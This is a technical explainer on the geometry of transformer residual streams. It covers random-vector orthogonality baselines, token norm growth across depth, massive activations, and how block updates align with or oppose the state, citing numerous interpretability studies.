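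### What counts as nearly orthogonal?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this for two random vectors of length 1. If the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) states that for large d, the angle follows a normal distribution around 90 degrees with a standard deviation of 1/√d radians.

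In 8,192 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.011, or about 0.6 degrees. A cosine of 0.1 is about nine standard deviations from that average, even though most people would call the corresponding angle, 84 degrees, nearly orthogonal.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Guda reports that in models between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions wide, the unembedding direction of the predicted token lay 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes along which states varied between prompts. At those widths, a random direction would typically lie within about one degree of perpendicular to any given axis. Guda finds it striking that the reported angles are so close to 90 degrees. But if they are angles to single axes, the unembedding direction is more aligned with those axes than chance would make it, and the extra alignment is what needs explaining.

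*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the baseline for vectors centred on zero, but real activations may share a large average component. If two otherwise random vectors each have 10 percent of their squared length along the same direction, their expected cosine is 0.1 at any width.

The vectors must also spread evenly over all d dimensions. If they vary mostly within a few, the effective number of dimensions replaces d. Guda estimated this number at about 14 for the states over a set of open-ended prompts, after removing the direction of the predicted token. Centred vectors with that spread would have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.27, so a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable. A fairer baseline for an update-to-state cosine would come from pairing each state with the same block's update from an unrelated prompt.

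### Many small steps

Suppose the token norm grows by 4.5 percent at each of 36 blocks, a realistic rate, and every update is orthogonal to the starting state and to all earlier updates. If r is the ratio of the update's length to the current state's length, then √(1 + r²) = 1.045, so r is about 0.30. Each block turns the state by 17 degrees, and consecutive states have a cosine of 0.96. Over 36 blocks the norm grows by a factor of 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9. The starting vector is still in the sum at its original length, so its cosine with the final state is 1/4.9, or about 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees.

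Each of the 36 turns of 17 degrees goes into a new dimension, so the angle from the start can approach 90 degrees but never pass it. If each update were still perpendicular to the current state but all the updates lay in one plane, every norm and every cosine between consecutive states would be the same, but the turns would add up to more than 600 degrees and take the state around the plane more than one and a half times. So r and c alone do not determine where the stream ends up. If the updates all pointed along the state instead, the same r of 0.30 would multiply the norm by more than 10,000 without turning the state.

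Real models start with a large update. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports that when GPT-2 processed 512 random tokens, the average norm after the first layer was 10.9 times that of the embedding, and the embedding's cosine similarity with every later state was close to 0. The first layer's update was therefore much longer than the embedding it was added to, and it accounted for nearly all of the turn away from the embedding's direction.

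The size of an update relative to the state can also change with depth. Suppose the starting state and every update have the same length u. If they are all orthogonal, the state entering block l has length √l · u, and the relative update size is 1/√l. If they all point the same way, the state has length l · u, and the relative size is 1/l. At block 36, an update is 17 percent of the state's length in the orthogonal case but only 3 percent in the aligned case. If every second update cancels the one before, the relative size does not decline with depth, but the state returns to its starting value after every second update.

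Independent random updates behave much like orthogonal ones. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that a sum of n independent terms centred on zero is typically of order √n rather than n, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A slight but consistent alignment has a large effect, however. If n updates of length u have an average update-to-update cosine of ρ, their sum has length

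u√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If 36 updates each have length u and every pair has cosine similarity ρ, their sum has length 6u when ρ = 0, but about 12.7u when ρ = 0.1. Any single pair would look almost orthogonal at ρ = 0.1, but the small overlaps add up over 630 pairs.

Gahtan and colleagues compare trained models with the orthogonal case. They define an effective depth, which equals the number of layers L if the states at different depths are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. With equal-sized orthogonal updates and no starting vector, states i and j (with i before j) have a cosine of √(i/j) and a CKA of i/j. The effective depth is then 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any L. A low effective depth therefore doesn't show that blocks are idle. Models with random weights also had effective depths below 2.

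In fifteen of sixteen trained language models, effective depth was 21 to 44 percent below this yardstick. Allowing for the measured sizes of the updates did not close the gap. When Gahtan and colleagues also allowed for the measured similarity between updates, the predicted effective depth fell below the actual value in every model. They conclude that the gap arises largely because trained blocks make updates in correlated directions.

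The accumulated change can matter more than you would expect from how similar the states are. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes an experiment that fed information from a deeper layer of a model back to a shallower one. Feeding back only the difference between the two layers' states improved next-token prediction more than feeding back the whole deeper state. Feeding back the shallower state helped little or not at all.

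### What orthogonality protects

Suppose that the state holds a value x along a direction a of length 1, and that a block adds a value y along another such direction b. A later block that takes the dot product of the stream with a obtains

x + y(a · b)

If a and b are orthogonal, the later block recovers x exactly. With more directions, all mutually orthogonal, projecting the sum onto each one recovers its value. Blocks can then add new information without overwriting the old. Normalisation still shrinks the values when the state grows, but it preserves their proportions.

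However, an update can be orthogonal to the state and still overwrite information in it. In the toy model, block 1 added (0, 0, 1, 0) to (3, 4, 0, 0), which left the first two entries unchanged. Adding (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) instead would give (2.2, 4.6, 0, 0). This update has the same length and is also orthogonal to the state, so it produces the same new norm and the same state-to-state cosine, but it changes both of the first two entries. To protect the old information, an update must be orthogonal to the directions that later blocks use, and c near zero does not guarantee that.

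A stream of width d has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but it can hold many more if small overlaps are acceptable. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) gives a law for the smallest angle among n random vectors, which implies that the largest cosine between any two is roughly 2√(ln n/d). Among a million random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.08, or an angle of about 85 degrees.

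The overlaps add up when many features are active together. If k other features have the same strength as the one a block reads, and their directions are random, the typical error in the reading is √(k/d) times that strength. At d = 8,192, this is 11 percent for 100 active features and 49 percent for 2,000. A stream can therefore store more features than it has dimensions only if few of them are active at once. Errors that share a sign grow much faster, in proportion to k. Ten other features of equal strength, each with a cosine of 0.1 with the direction being read, produce an error as large as the correct value.

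The same problem arises in the unembedding, because a vocabulary usually has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. As Guda notes, the predicted token has to outscore every other token, but an update that strengthens one token's direction also shifts the logits of other tokens.

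## How fast does the token norm grow with depth, and why?

Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured the growth rate of 4.5 percent per block in GPT-2 XL in 2023. The norm grows at different rates in other pre-norm models, and in a few it shrinks near the end, but it usually rises over most of the depth. Later blocks add longer vectors, apparently because of their own weights and gains, though it is still unclear why training produces this pattern. The first token is an exception, because a few of its coordinates become very large in an early block and late blocks cancel them.

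### Growth in GPT-2 and other models

Heimersheim and Turner ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, and recorded the token norm at every position and depth. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norms formed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so they grew by a nearly constant percentage per layer.

In most of the other GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In the two smallest, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small, the growth rate itself increased with depth. In some of the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the norm fell in the last layers, which surprised Heimersheim and Turner.

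Exponential growth requires the updates to lengthen along with the state, because updates of equal length would lengthen it at most in proportion to depth. In GPT-2 XL the updates did lengthen this way, although the attention outputs fell behind the trend from about layer 30. The state also grew faster than it would have if updates of the measured lengths had been uncorrelated, so the updates must have pointed partly in the direction of the state.

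### Two theories

Heimersheim and Turner considered two ways a sublayer's output norm could grow with the state's norm even though the sublayer's input is normalised. Later layers might have larger weights or gains, or the normalised states might carry hidden information that increases the output norm, such as the number of features present.

Their example of hidden information uses two vectors of length 1, x = ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and y = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1). One neuron detects the pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1) and another detects (−1, 0, 1, 0). Both have large weights and a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The first neuron outputs nearly 1 for both vectors, while the second outputs 0.5 for x and nearly 1 for y. The output vector is therefore about 1.12 long for x and 1.41 for y, even though the inputs are equally long. If later states contained more features, the outputs could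 lengthen without any change in the weights.

If larger weights are responsible, later layers should produce longer outputs even from inputs that don't depend on the layer. For attention, Heimersheim and Turner multiplied each head's value and output matrices together and took the square root of the sum of the product's squared entries, which indicates how long the output would be for a random input. This quantity grew at about the same rate as the actual attention outputs. But when they passed a random vector through all 25 heads and added the results, the sum was five times as long as the actual output. To explain the difference, they suggested that heads may give extra weight to the first token, whose contribution may be small.

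They also fed random vectors to the MLPs. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs lengthened at the expected 4.5 percent per layer. These outputs were much longer than those for real states, because random vectors activated about four times as many neurons. None of the MLP's matrices or biases grew at the expected rate on its own. Instead, the share of active neurons rose exponentially between layer 5 and about layer 20, even for random inputs.

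These results favour larger weights as the explanation, in the broad sense that later layers' parameters produce longer outputs. They do not rule out a contribution from hidden information, and the MLP outputs match the trend over only part of the depth. The software had also merged LayerNorm's gains into the neighbouring matrices, so the growth in the attention weights may be growth in the gains.

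### Why would training favour growth?

Heimersheim and Turner's best guess is that the norm grows because overshadowing old information is easier than deleting it. For example, the toy model's RMSNorm turns both (3, 4, 0, 0) and (30, 40, 0, 0) into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), so a block must respond to both states with the same update. Adding (−3, 0, 0, 0) erases the first entry of the shorter state but removes only a tenth of it from the longer one. Writing new information at a greater length doesn't require matching the old entry's size. The old vector stays in the sum, but normalisation shrinks it as the state grows.

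This argument depends on how unpredictable the token norm is. Figliolia and Millidge note that a layer can fit its output to the average norm at its depth, though it will overshoot for unusually short states and undershoot for unusually long ones. A block could still learn to cancel old information fairly well if most norms at its depth are close to the average. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated norms in seven models, which weakens the argument that cancelling is hard. (The paper attributes the constraint on the stream's norm to normalisation, but pre-norm normalises only the copy that a sublayer receives.) Heimersheim and Turner suggested that the EleutherAI models might have learned to predict the norm well enough to cancel some of the state.

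### Weight decay and the gains

The token norm grows exponentially over some stretches of depth in the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, even though all three were trained with weight decay (0.1 for OPT and GPT-Neo, 0.01 for Pythia). Weight decay should work against this growth because it penalises the larger weights that a sublayer generally needs to write a longer vector. Figliolia and Millidge argue that weight decay keeps late blocks from writing vectors long enough to match the stream, which contributes to dilution.

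Many training programs exempt the normalisation gains from weight decay. Doubling a layer's gains doubles the output of the matrix that follows, so training can enlarge the gains and shrink the matrix, which reduces the penalty without changing the function. In the gated MLPs of Llama-style models, doubling the gains can roughly quadruple the output, because these MLPs multiply two functions of the same input.

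The gains are not always exempt from weight decay. OLMo 2's training configuration appears to apply it to them. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) treats whether to decay the gains as an unresolved practical question, and shows that gains speed up training but do not enlarge the set of functions a pre-norm model can compute.

### Do the gains encode depth?

*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined the gains of 16 pretrained models from nine families. In most of them, the gains applied before the MLP grow with depth and change direction. In Llama 2 7B, about 99 percent of the entries follow nearly the same rising curve, and the change of direction comes from the few outliers. On a two-dimensional map that places similar gain vectors close together, successive layers trace an arc of about 143 degrees. Srivastava and Kanan conclude that the gains encode each layer's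 depth, much as position embeddings encode a token's position in the text.

The gains before attention show no clear pattern in the pre-norm models, and neither do the MLP gains of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B. In Phi-2, only the change of direction is clear. The arc may exaggerate the rotation, because two vectors whose entries are all positive cannot be more than 90 degrees apart.

A simpler explanation than the network using such gains to encode depth is that larger gains let late MLPs write longer vectors. The clearest support comes from Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, where the MLP output gains rise almost steadily with depth. These models also normalise each sublayer's output, so the output gain directly controls the length of the update. An observer could infer a layer's depth from the gains, but the same is true of any parameter that changes steadily with depth. That does not show that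 the network uses them as a code, and each layer already has its own weights.

Srivastava and Kanan also trained models in which all layers share one gain vector, which a few learned numbers scale and rotate according to depth. They applied this vector to both the inputs and outputs of the sublayers. At 1.3 billion parameters, this design reached the loss of an ordinary pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. In a separate comparison at the same size, the variance of its final stream was four times as high. The learned schedule weakened the sublayers' inputs and strengthened their outputs. An ordinary pre-norm model has no output gain, so larger input gains may be the easiest way for it to write longer vectors.

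These models used no weight decay, so avoiding its penalty cannot explain why their streams grew. In smaller models with normalised outputs, scaling the gains with depth helped more than rotating them, though doing both worked best. The experiments show that a growing norm need not harm training, but most of the benefit may come from controlling the size of inputs and outputs rather than from giving layers information about their depth.

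### The first token and massive activations

Heimersheim and Turner left the first position out of their averages. In GPT-2 XL, this position held an end-of-text token whose norm rose steeply, levelled off far above the norms at other positions, and fell after about layer 35. Padding tokens behaved similarly. These positions do not attend to others, so their states are predictable, and Heimersheim and Turner suggested that blocks can therefore learn to cancel them. This fits their explanation of why the norm grows at other positions.

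A few coordinates, known as massive activations, account for most of the first token's norm. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. The table gives the paper's average values for the largest such coordinate at the first token, and what the last layers add to that coordinate.

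| Model | Early layers | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −300.5 | none | 299.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | −1,211 | 414.8 | 824 |
| GPT-2 | −449.8 | 169.9 | 277.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −9,057 | 9,178 | 2,688 |

In the first three models, the late values cancel the early one to within about 3 percent. Qwen2.5's values cancel less closely, but several of its early and late layers have large values, so these entries may not include everything written to the coordinate.

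Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace how this happens in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early sublayers write the huge values, and a few late sublayers cancel them by writing their negatives. The sublayers in between typically make contributions to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the skip connection carries the values forward almost unchanged. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer rather than accumulating.

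For the affected coordinates, Sun and colleagues approximate the output of Llama 2 7B's gated MLP as

λ(s · x)²

where x is the normalised state, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Doubling s · x quadruples the output. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they grow together and keep fixed ratios. The first token can attend only to itself, which reduces attention to a fixed linear map. That map turns the token's state toward s almost regardless of which token it is. In seven models, over 98 percent of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines can do so elsewhere in a text because, in early layers, they attend mostly to themselves.

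*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that massive activations appear once a single coordinate of the MLP's input passes a threshold.

### How massive activations develop in training

Normalisation removes the state's length from the next sublayer's input, so it is not obvious why training would produce such large numbers. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) finds a reason in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink, and each position that attends to this token adds to its gradient. That gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average for the next 31 tokens. The backward pass through RMSNorm divides the gradient by the root mean square of the state's entries, so a longer state makes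 the gradient smaller.

Chen and colleagues tested this by weakening the gradients that reach the attention values. The massive activations shrank substantially, but the attention sinks remained. The same happened when they changed only the backward pass, which did not alter how the model computed its predictions. This is good evidence that gradients drive the growth.

The need to control gradients explains why these coordinates become large, but not why they stop growing. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed them through training. In a model with 51 million parameters, the typical activation at the first token's sink kept rising after they switched weight decay off, but fell if they left it on. The largest coordinate's peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is now the strength of the weight decay, so quadrupling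 the decay roughly halves the peak.

McClendon and colleagues explain this as a balance between training, which enlarges the weights that write to the coordinate at a fractional rate G, and weight decay, which shrinks them at rate λ. The coordinate grows while G exceeds λ and peaks when the two are equal. If G is proportional to 1/m², where m is the coordinate's size, the peak must be proportional to 1/√λ. They inferred the 1/m² relationship from the measured peaks, so the peaks are not an independent test of it. The balance also doesn't explain the later decline, when the activation shrank even though the weights kept growing. Sun and colleagues found the same effect of weight decay at 7 billion parameters, where the largest activation reached 12,275 without it and 3,818 with it.

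Chance largely determines which coordinates become massive. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed shared none of their top three coordinates. In one run, the eventual top three were already in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. From step 16,000 to the end, their share of the sink token's squared norm rose from 55 to 99 percent.

The stream can be rotated without changing what a model computes, so it is odd that the outliers fall on single coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as ones without the rotations, but their streams had no outlier coordinates. They ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, an optimizer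 that scales the update to each weight separately. McClendon and colleagues' results also suggest that Adam is responsible. The raw gradients were too weak to keep those coordinates large despite weight decay, but Adam's rescaling made them strong enough.

Massive activations are not necessary for good predictions. When Sun and colleagues normalised sublayer outputs as well as inputs, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8.

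### Averages over tokens

The first token alone can distort an average norm. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, nine with a norm of 100 and the first with a norm of 10,000. The mean is 1,090, although the median is 100. If the nine ordinary norms double over the middle layers while the first stays constant, the mean rises by only 8 percent. When a late block cancels the massive activations, the mean drops sharply even if every other token's norm is still growing. In a 512-token prompt, the same first token would raise the mean only to 119, so the measured growth also depends on the prompt's length. Medians, or averages that exclude the first token and any others with massive activations, avoid this problem.

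Cosines can mislead in the same way. Suppose a state has one coordinate of 1,000 and the rest of the vector has length 50. If a block replaced the rest with an orthogonal vector of length 50, the cosine between the states before and after the block would still be 0.998. As *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* points out, massive activations stay roughly constant across inputs, so they can dominate the norm while accounting for little of the variation between states.

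## How large is each block's update, and which way does it point?

On average across a model's blocks, an update is roughly a fifth to a half as long as the state. Most updates are closer to perpendicular to the state than parallel to it, but the parallel component is often larger than expected by chance, and its sign changes with depth. This component barely affects how far a block turns the state, but it can greatly affect how fast the token norm grows.

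### Size relative to the state

Gahtan and colleagues measured the average relative update size in six models. The table lists their figures and, for comparison, the average calculated for updates that are equally long and mutually orthogonal. The relative size of such an update at block l is 1/√l.

| Model | Blocks | Measured average | Equal orthogonal updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
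| OLMo 2 1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Gahtan and colleagues divided each update by the state after the block, which gives slightly lower values than dividing by the state before it. They also averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a passage, so some differences between tokens cancelled out. Even so, the measured sizes fall with depth about as fast as the yardstick. A deep model's small average update may simply reflect the number of terms in the sum.

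An average over blocks doesn't show how update size varies within a model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured every block and sublayer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 blocks, on ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The relative update size stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few blocks. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 showed much the same pattern.

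Csordás and colleagues expected some decline in relative update size, because the stream grows with depth and weight decay discourages later layers from making proportionally larger updates. But that decline would be gradual. With equal-sized, orthogonal updates, the relative size would fall by only 12 percent between blocks 35 and 45, so something learned in training probably causes the sharp drop.

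The drop is not universal either. In the Qwen 3 models, later blocks kept more of their relative size, especially in the 14B version. The 32B version was the only one whose early blocks mattered less than its late ones.

Updates can get longer even as their relative size shrinks. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured the absolute length of updates in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. The lengths were roughly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third of the model. MLP updates were consistently longer than attention updates. The state-to-state cosine also rose with depth. So the late updates were longer, but the state they were added to had grown even faster.

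Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate of the stream against its rate of change through the 64 sublayers. The path made an average of 10.7 full turns, and they compare this behavior to unstable periodic orbits. However, any fluctuating quantity tends to circle in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. A coordinate that took independent random steps would make about 11 turns if the rate is computed by averaging the steps on either side. Their control shuffled the order of the layers, which breaks the link between value and rate, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

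### Writing, erasing and strengthening

Csordás and colleagues also measured the update-to-state cosine. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a short stretch, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle of the network, it switches sharply to positive, at about the depth where the relative update size drops.

They interpret a cosine of zero as writing a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing features, and a positive cosine as strengthening existing features. On this reading, much of the model's first half removes information, and its second half reinforces what remains. From experiments with skipping layers, they also concluded that the layers' role changes halfway through the model.

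They give two caveats for this interpretation. It assumes that features are orthogonal, but a model may store many features along overlapping directions. It can also miss new features when a block writes them while erasing or strengthening others. Suppose the state is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the update is (−0.3, −0.4, 1, 0). The cosine between them is −0.45, which suggests erasing. But the update removes only a tenth of the old vector, and 80 percent of the update's squared length lies along a new axis.

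An update with a negative cosine can still lengthen the state. For example, an update with r = 0.3 and a cosine of −0.1 lengthens it by 1.5 percent. The token norm can therefore keep growing through the phase in which cosines are mostly negative.

The sign pattern seems fairly robust in the Qwen2.5 family. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the measurement on twelve models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using commonsense questions, GSM8K and competition mathematics. They averaged the cosines for attention, MLPs and whole blocks, and found the layer where the average turned from negative to positive. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, that layer was between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the model. Neither harder problems nor training on long chains of reasoning consistently moved it deeper.

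Hu and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where the gap between the intermediate and final predictions had fallen to half its maximum. In all but one combination, this point came after the cosine's change of sign, usually after more than 80 percent of the layers. Csordás and colleagues had reported that predictions in Llama 3.1 70B begin to converge at about the depth where the sign changes. Both findings can be true because convergence can begin well before it is half complete. But the cosine can turn positive long before the answer can be decoded with the unembedding, so "strengthening" does not necessarily mean strengthening a prediction.

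Evidence from the weights also complicates the idea that models erase first and strengthen later. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the MLP neurons of twelve models. In a gated MLP, each neuron has a gate vector g, an input vector w and an output vector o. For a normalised state x, it adds

Swish(g · x)(w · x) o

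to the stream, where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Suppose the gate is open, so that Swish(g · x) is positive. If o points the same way as w, the neuron strengthens the feature it detects. If o points the opposite way, it weakens that feature.

In all twelve models, the median cosine between w and o was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. This is roughly the reverse of the order that Csordás and colleagues propose. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in models cannot fully explain the disagreement.

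Both measurements can still be correct. The update-to-state cosine depends most on the directions where the state and the update are both large, while the median counts every neuron equally, however rarely it activates. A late MLP could increase the state's component along one dominant direction while most of its neurons weaken small features. Attention also contributes to the block's update, and a slightly negative gate value reverses a neuron's effect. The conflict is a reason not to assume that the sign of one cosine describes what a block does to features in general.

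### Neighbouring blocks often oppose each other

The state is a sum of earlier updates, so the update-to-state cosine is itself a sum of update-to-update cosines. Leaving out the embedding, the cosine for block k is

Σⱼ (‖Δⱼ‖/‖hₖ₋₁‖) cos(Δₖ, Δⱼ)

where j runs over the earlier blocks. A few strongly opposed updates can make this sum negative, and many weakly aligned ones can make it positive. For example, take 36 earlier updates of equal length, with a cosine of 0.1 between every pair. If a new update also has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them, its cosine with their sum is 0.28. Updates can therefore be nearly orthogonal to one another without being nearly orthogonal to the state.

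*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosines between pairs of block updates on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the updates of adjacent blocks had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Updates from blocks further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively aligned. The opposition between adjacent blocks was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, and it did not appear in GPT-2 or the Phi models.

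A cosine of −0.2 is far from chance in a 4,096-dimensional space. Patrawala and colleagues also used a stricter baseline, drawing the two updates independently from the actual outputs of their respective blocks. This accounts for outputs that occupy only a few dimensions or tend to point in a shared direction. Under this baseline, a typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations from the average.

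Updates from neighbouring blocks point partly in opposite directions, which may partly explain why the cosine between update and state is negative over a run of blocks. If the previous update is 0.3 times as long as the state, a cosine of −0.2 with that update contributes −0.06 to the current update's cosine with the state. The opposition and the negative cosines also both occur mainly in the earlier part of the model.

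The opposition develops during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 percent of pretraining, appeared in the middle layers by 21 percent, and then strengthened and spread. Most of it comes from the MLPs, whose outputs point against both the preceding MLP's output and the preceding attention output. Attention outputs tend to align with one another.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a block responds to its predecessor by changing the length of the predecessor's update before the next block received it. The next block's opposition to the update grew almost linearly with the update's length. The opposition is therefore at least partly a response to what the earlier block wrote, and not just the result of two blocks reacting to the same text in opposite ways.

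They then examined how a block responds to small changes in its input along different directions, and computed a number λ for each direction. A λ of −1 means the block cancels the change along that direction, and a λ of 0.5 means it amplifies the change by half. Among the directions that mattered most in the previous update, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5 when the two blocks opposed each other, and around 0 when they did not. So an opposing block cancels some parts of the previous update and amplifies others, rather than simply shrinking all of it.

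Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one block adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", for example, a block might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next block might remove the wrong ones. This is consistent with their finding that opposition was most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, and increased with the amount of preceding text. But they did not test the hypothesis directly, and identifying the cancelled features would be a better test than counting cancellations.

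Gahtan and colleagues found high similarity between the updates of neighbouring blocks, including 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their finding differs from these results because they measured similarity with CKA, which does not change if one reverses or rotates all the vectors at one depth. If every update were the exact negative of the one before, the cosine between neighbouring updates would be −1, but their CKA would be 1. A high CKA therefore does not show that two blocks push the state in the same direction.

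Updates can also become more aligned across the whole model while neighbouring updates oppose each other. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a "line-shape score" to measure how straight a token's path through the model is. The score is the number of updates divided by the length of their sum, after each update has been scaled to length 1. For 32 updates, the score is 1 if they all point the same way and √32, or about 5.7, if they are mutually orthogonal.

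Aubry and colleagues found that the paths became straighter during training. This can happen even if neighbouring updates partly oppose each other, because only 31 of the 496 pairs of updates in a 32-block model are adjacent. An average cosine of 0.013 in the other 465 pairs would offset a cosine of −0.2 in those 31.

### Editing the parallel and perpendicular components

He, Zhang and Yan split each update into components parallel and perpendicular to the state. They compared the lengths of these components at three depths in two Qwen3 models while the models generated text, and describe the parallel component as substantial at all three depths.

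A more exact figure comes from an experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, in which removing the component parallel to the residual state changed the attention outputs by an average of 25 percent of their length. This percentage is the absolute value of the cosine between update and state, so its average was 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. In a stream 1,024 numbers wide, two random directions would have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.025. The parallel component was therefore far larger than expected by chance, but it made up just 9 percent of the update's squared length.

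As in Qwen3-1.7B, parallel edits raised the loss of Qwen3-0.6B far less than perpendicular ones. Removing the parallel component of every MLP output raised the loss by 0.12, while removing the perpendicular component raised it by 16.

The second number is less informative than it looks, because any transformer should fail when the perpendicular components are removed. Without any of them, the state would always remain a multiple of the embedding. Removing them only from attention would stop almost all information from moving between positions, and removing them only from the MLPs would leave each MLP able only to rescale the state.

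He, Zhang and Yan also found that even slight changes to the perpendicular component raised perplexity steeply. But this component is usually much longer, so changing both components by the same percentage makes a larger edit to the perpendicular one. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* describes a fairer comparison by Vardhan and Sai Teja, who changed the state's direction while keeping its norm fixed. Their models were far more sensitive to this than to a comparable change in norm. The same paper also reports that rotating one component of the state disrupted a model's behaviour far more than shrinking it did.

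Together, these experiments are good evidence that direction matters more than length, as expected when sublayers receive normalised states. Parallel components may still serve a purpose, because rescaling the state changes how far later updates can turn it.

### A token's own value vector

Before an attention head writes to the stream, it averages vectors called values, one for each position it attends to. He, Zhang and Yan similarly split this average into a component parallel to the current token's value vector and a component perpendicular to it.

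The average includes the token's own value vector, so removing the whole component parallel to that vector deletes the token's own contribution as well as any similar material from other tokens. A second version kept the token's own contribution and removed the parallel component only from what the other tokens supplied. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Edit in every layer | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
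|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61.6 | 73.4 |
| Remove the part of attention's update parallel to the state | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| Remove the part of the value average parallel to the token's own value | 53.4 | 63.4 |
| Same, but keep the token's own contribution | 60.1 | 73.3 |

(The second row had its own baseline run, so its distance from the first row is approximate.)

Keeping the token's own contribution prevents most of the damage, even though this edit changes the attention output more than removing the component parallel to the state does. In Qwen3-0.6B, the changes were 49 percent and 25 percent of the output's length, respectively, so the size of an edit is a poor predictor of the damage it does.

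The parallel material from other tokens seems dispensable for short questions, but not for tasks that require finding and combining information across a long text. He, Zhang and Yan call this material redundant, but their results on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, do not support that. When they removed all of it and kept the token's own contribution, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 86.9 to 75.6 percent with 4,000 tokens of context, and from 79.3 to 62.0 percent with 12,000 tokens. Removing only half lowered its scores by 0.2 and 2.4 points. Some smaller models lost more from this half removal at 4,000 tokens, including 4.8 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 5.3 for Gemma 3 1B.

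### Compression and training

He, Zhang and Yan also applied the split to model compression, comparing the updates of Qwen3-4B with those of four compressed versions. One version stored each weight in 4 bits, and the other three had half their weights set to zero, in increasingly rigid patterns. Versions that performed better had smaller perpendicular errors in their updates, but not consistently smaller parallel errors.

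They conclude that compression methods should minimise perpendicular error rather than total error, but their figures weaken this conclusion. In the attention outputs, the perpendicular error was 87.5 to 98 percent as long as the total error, and the two correlated at 0.97 or more across layers. The total error would therefore have ranked the four versions in the same order. In this experiment, they also split the error relative to the original update rather than the state, so the perpendicular error need not be perpendicular to the state.

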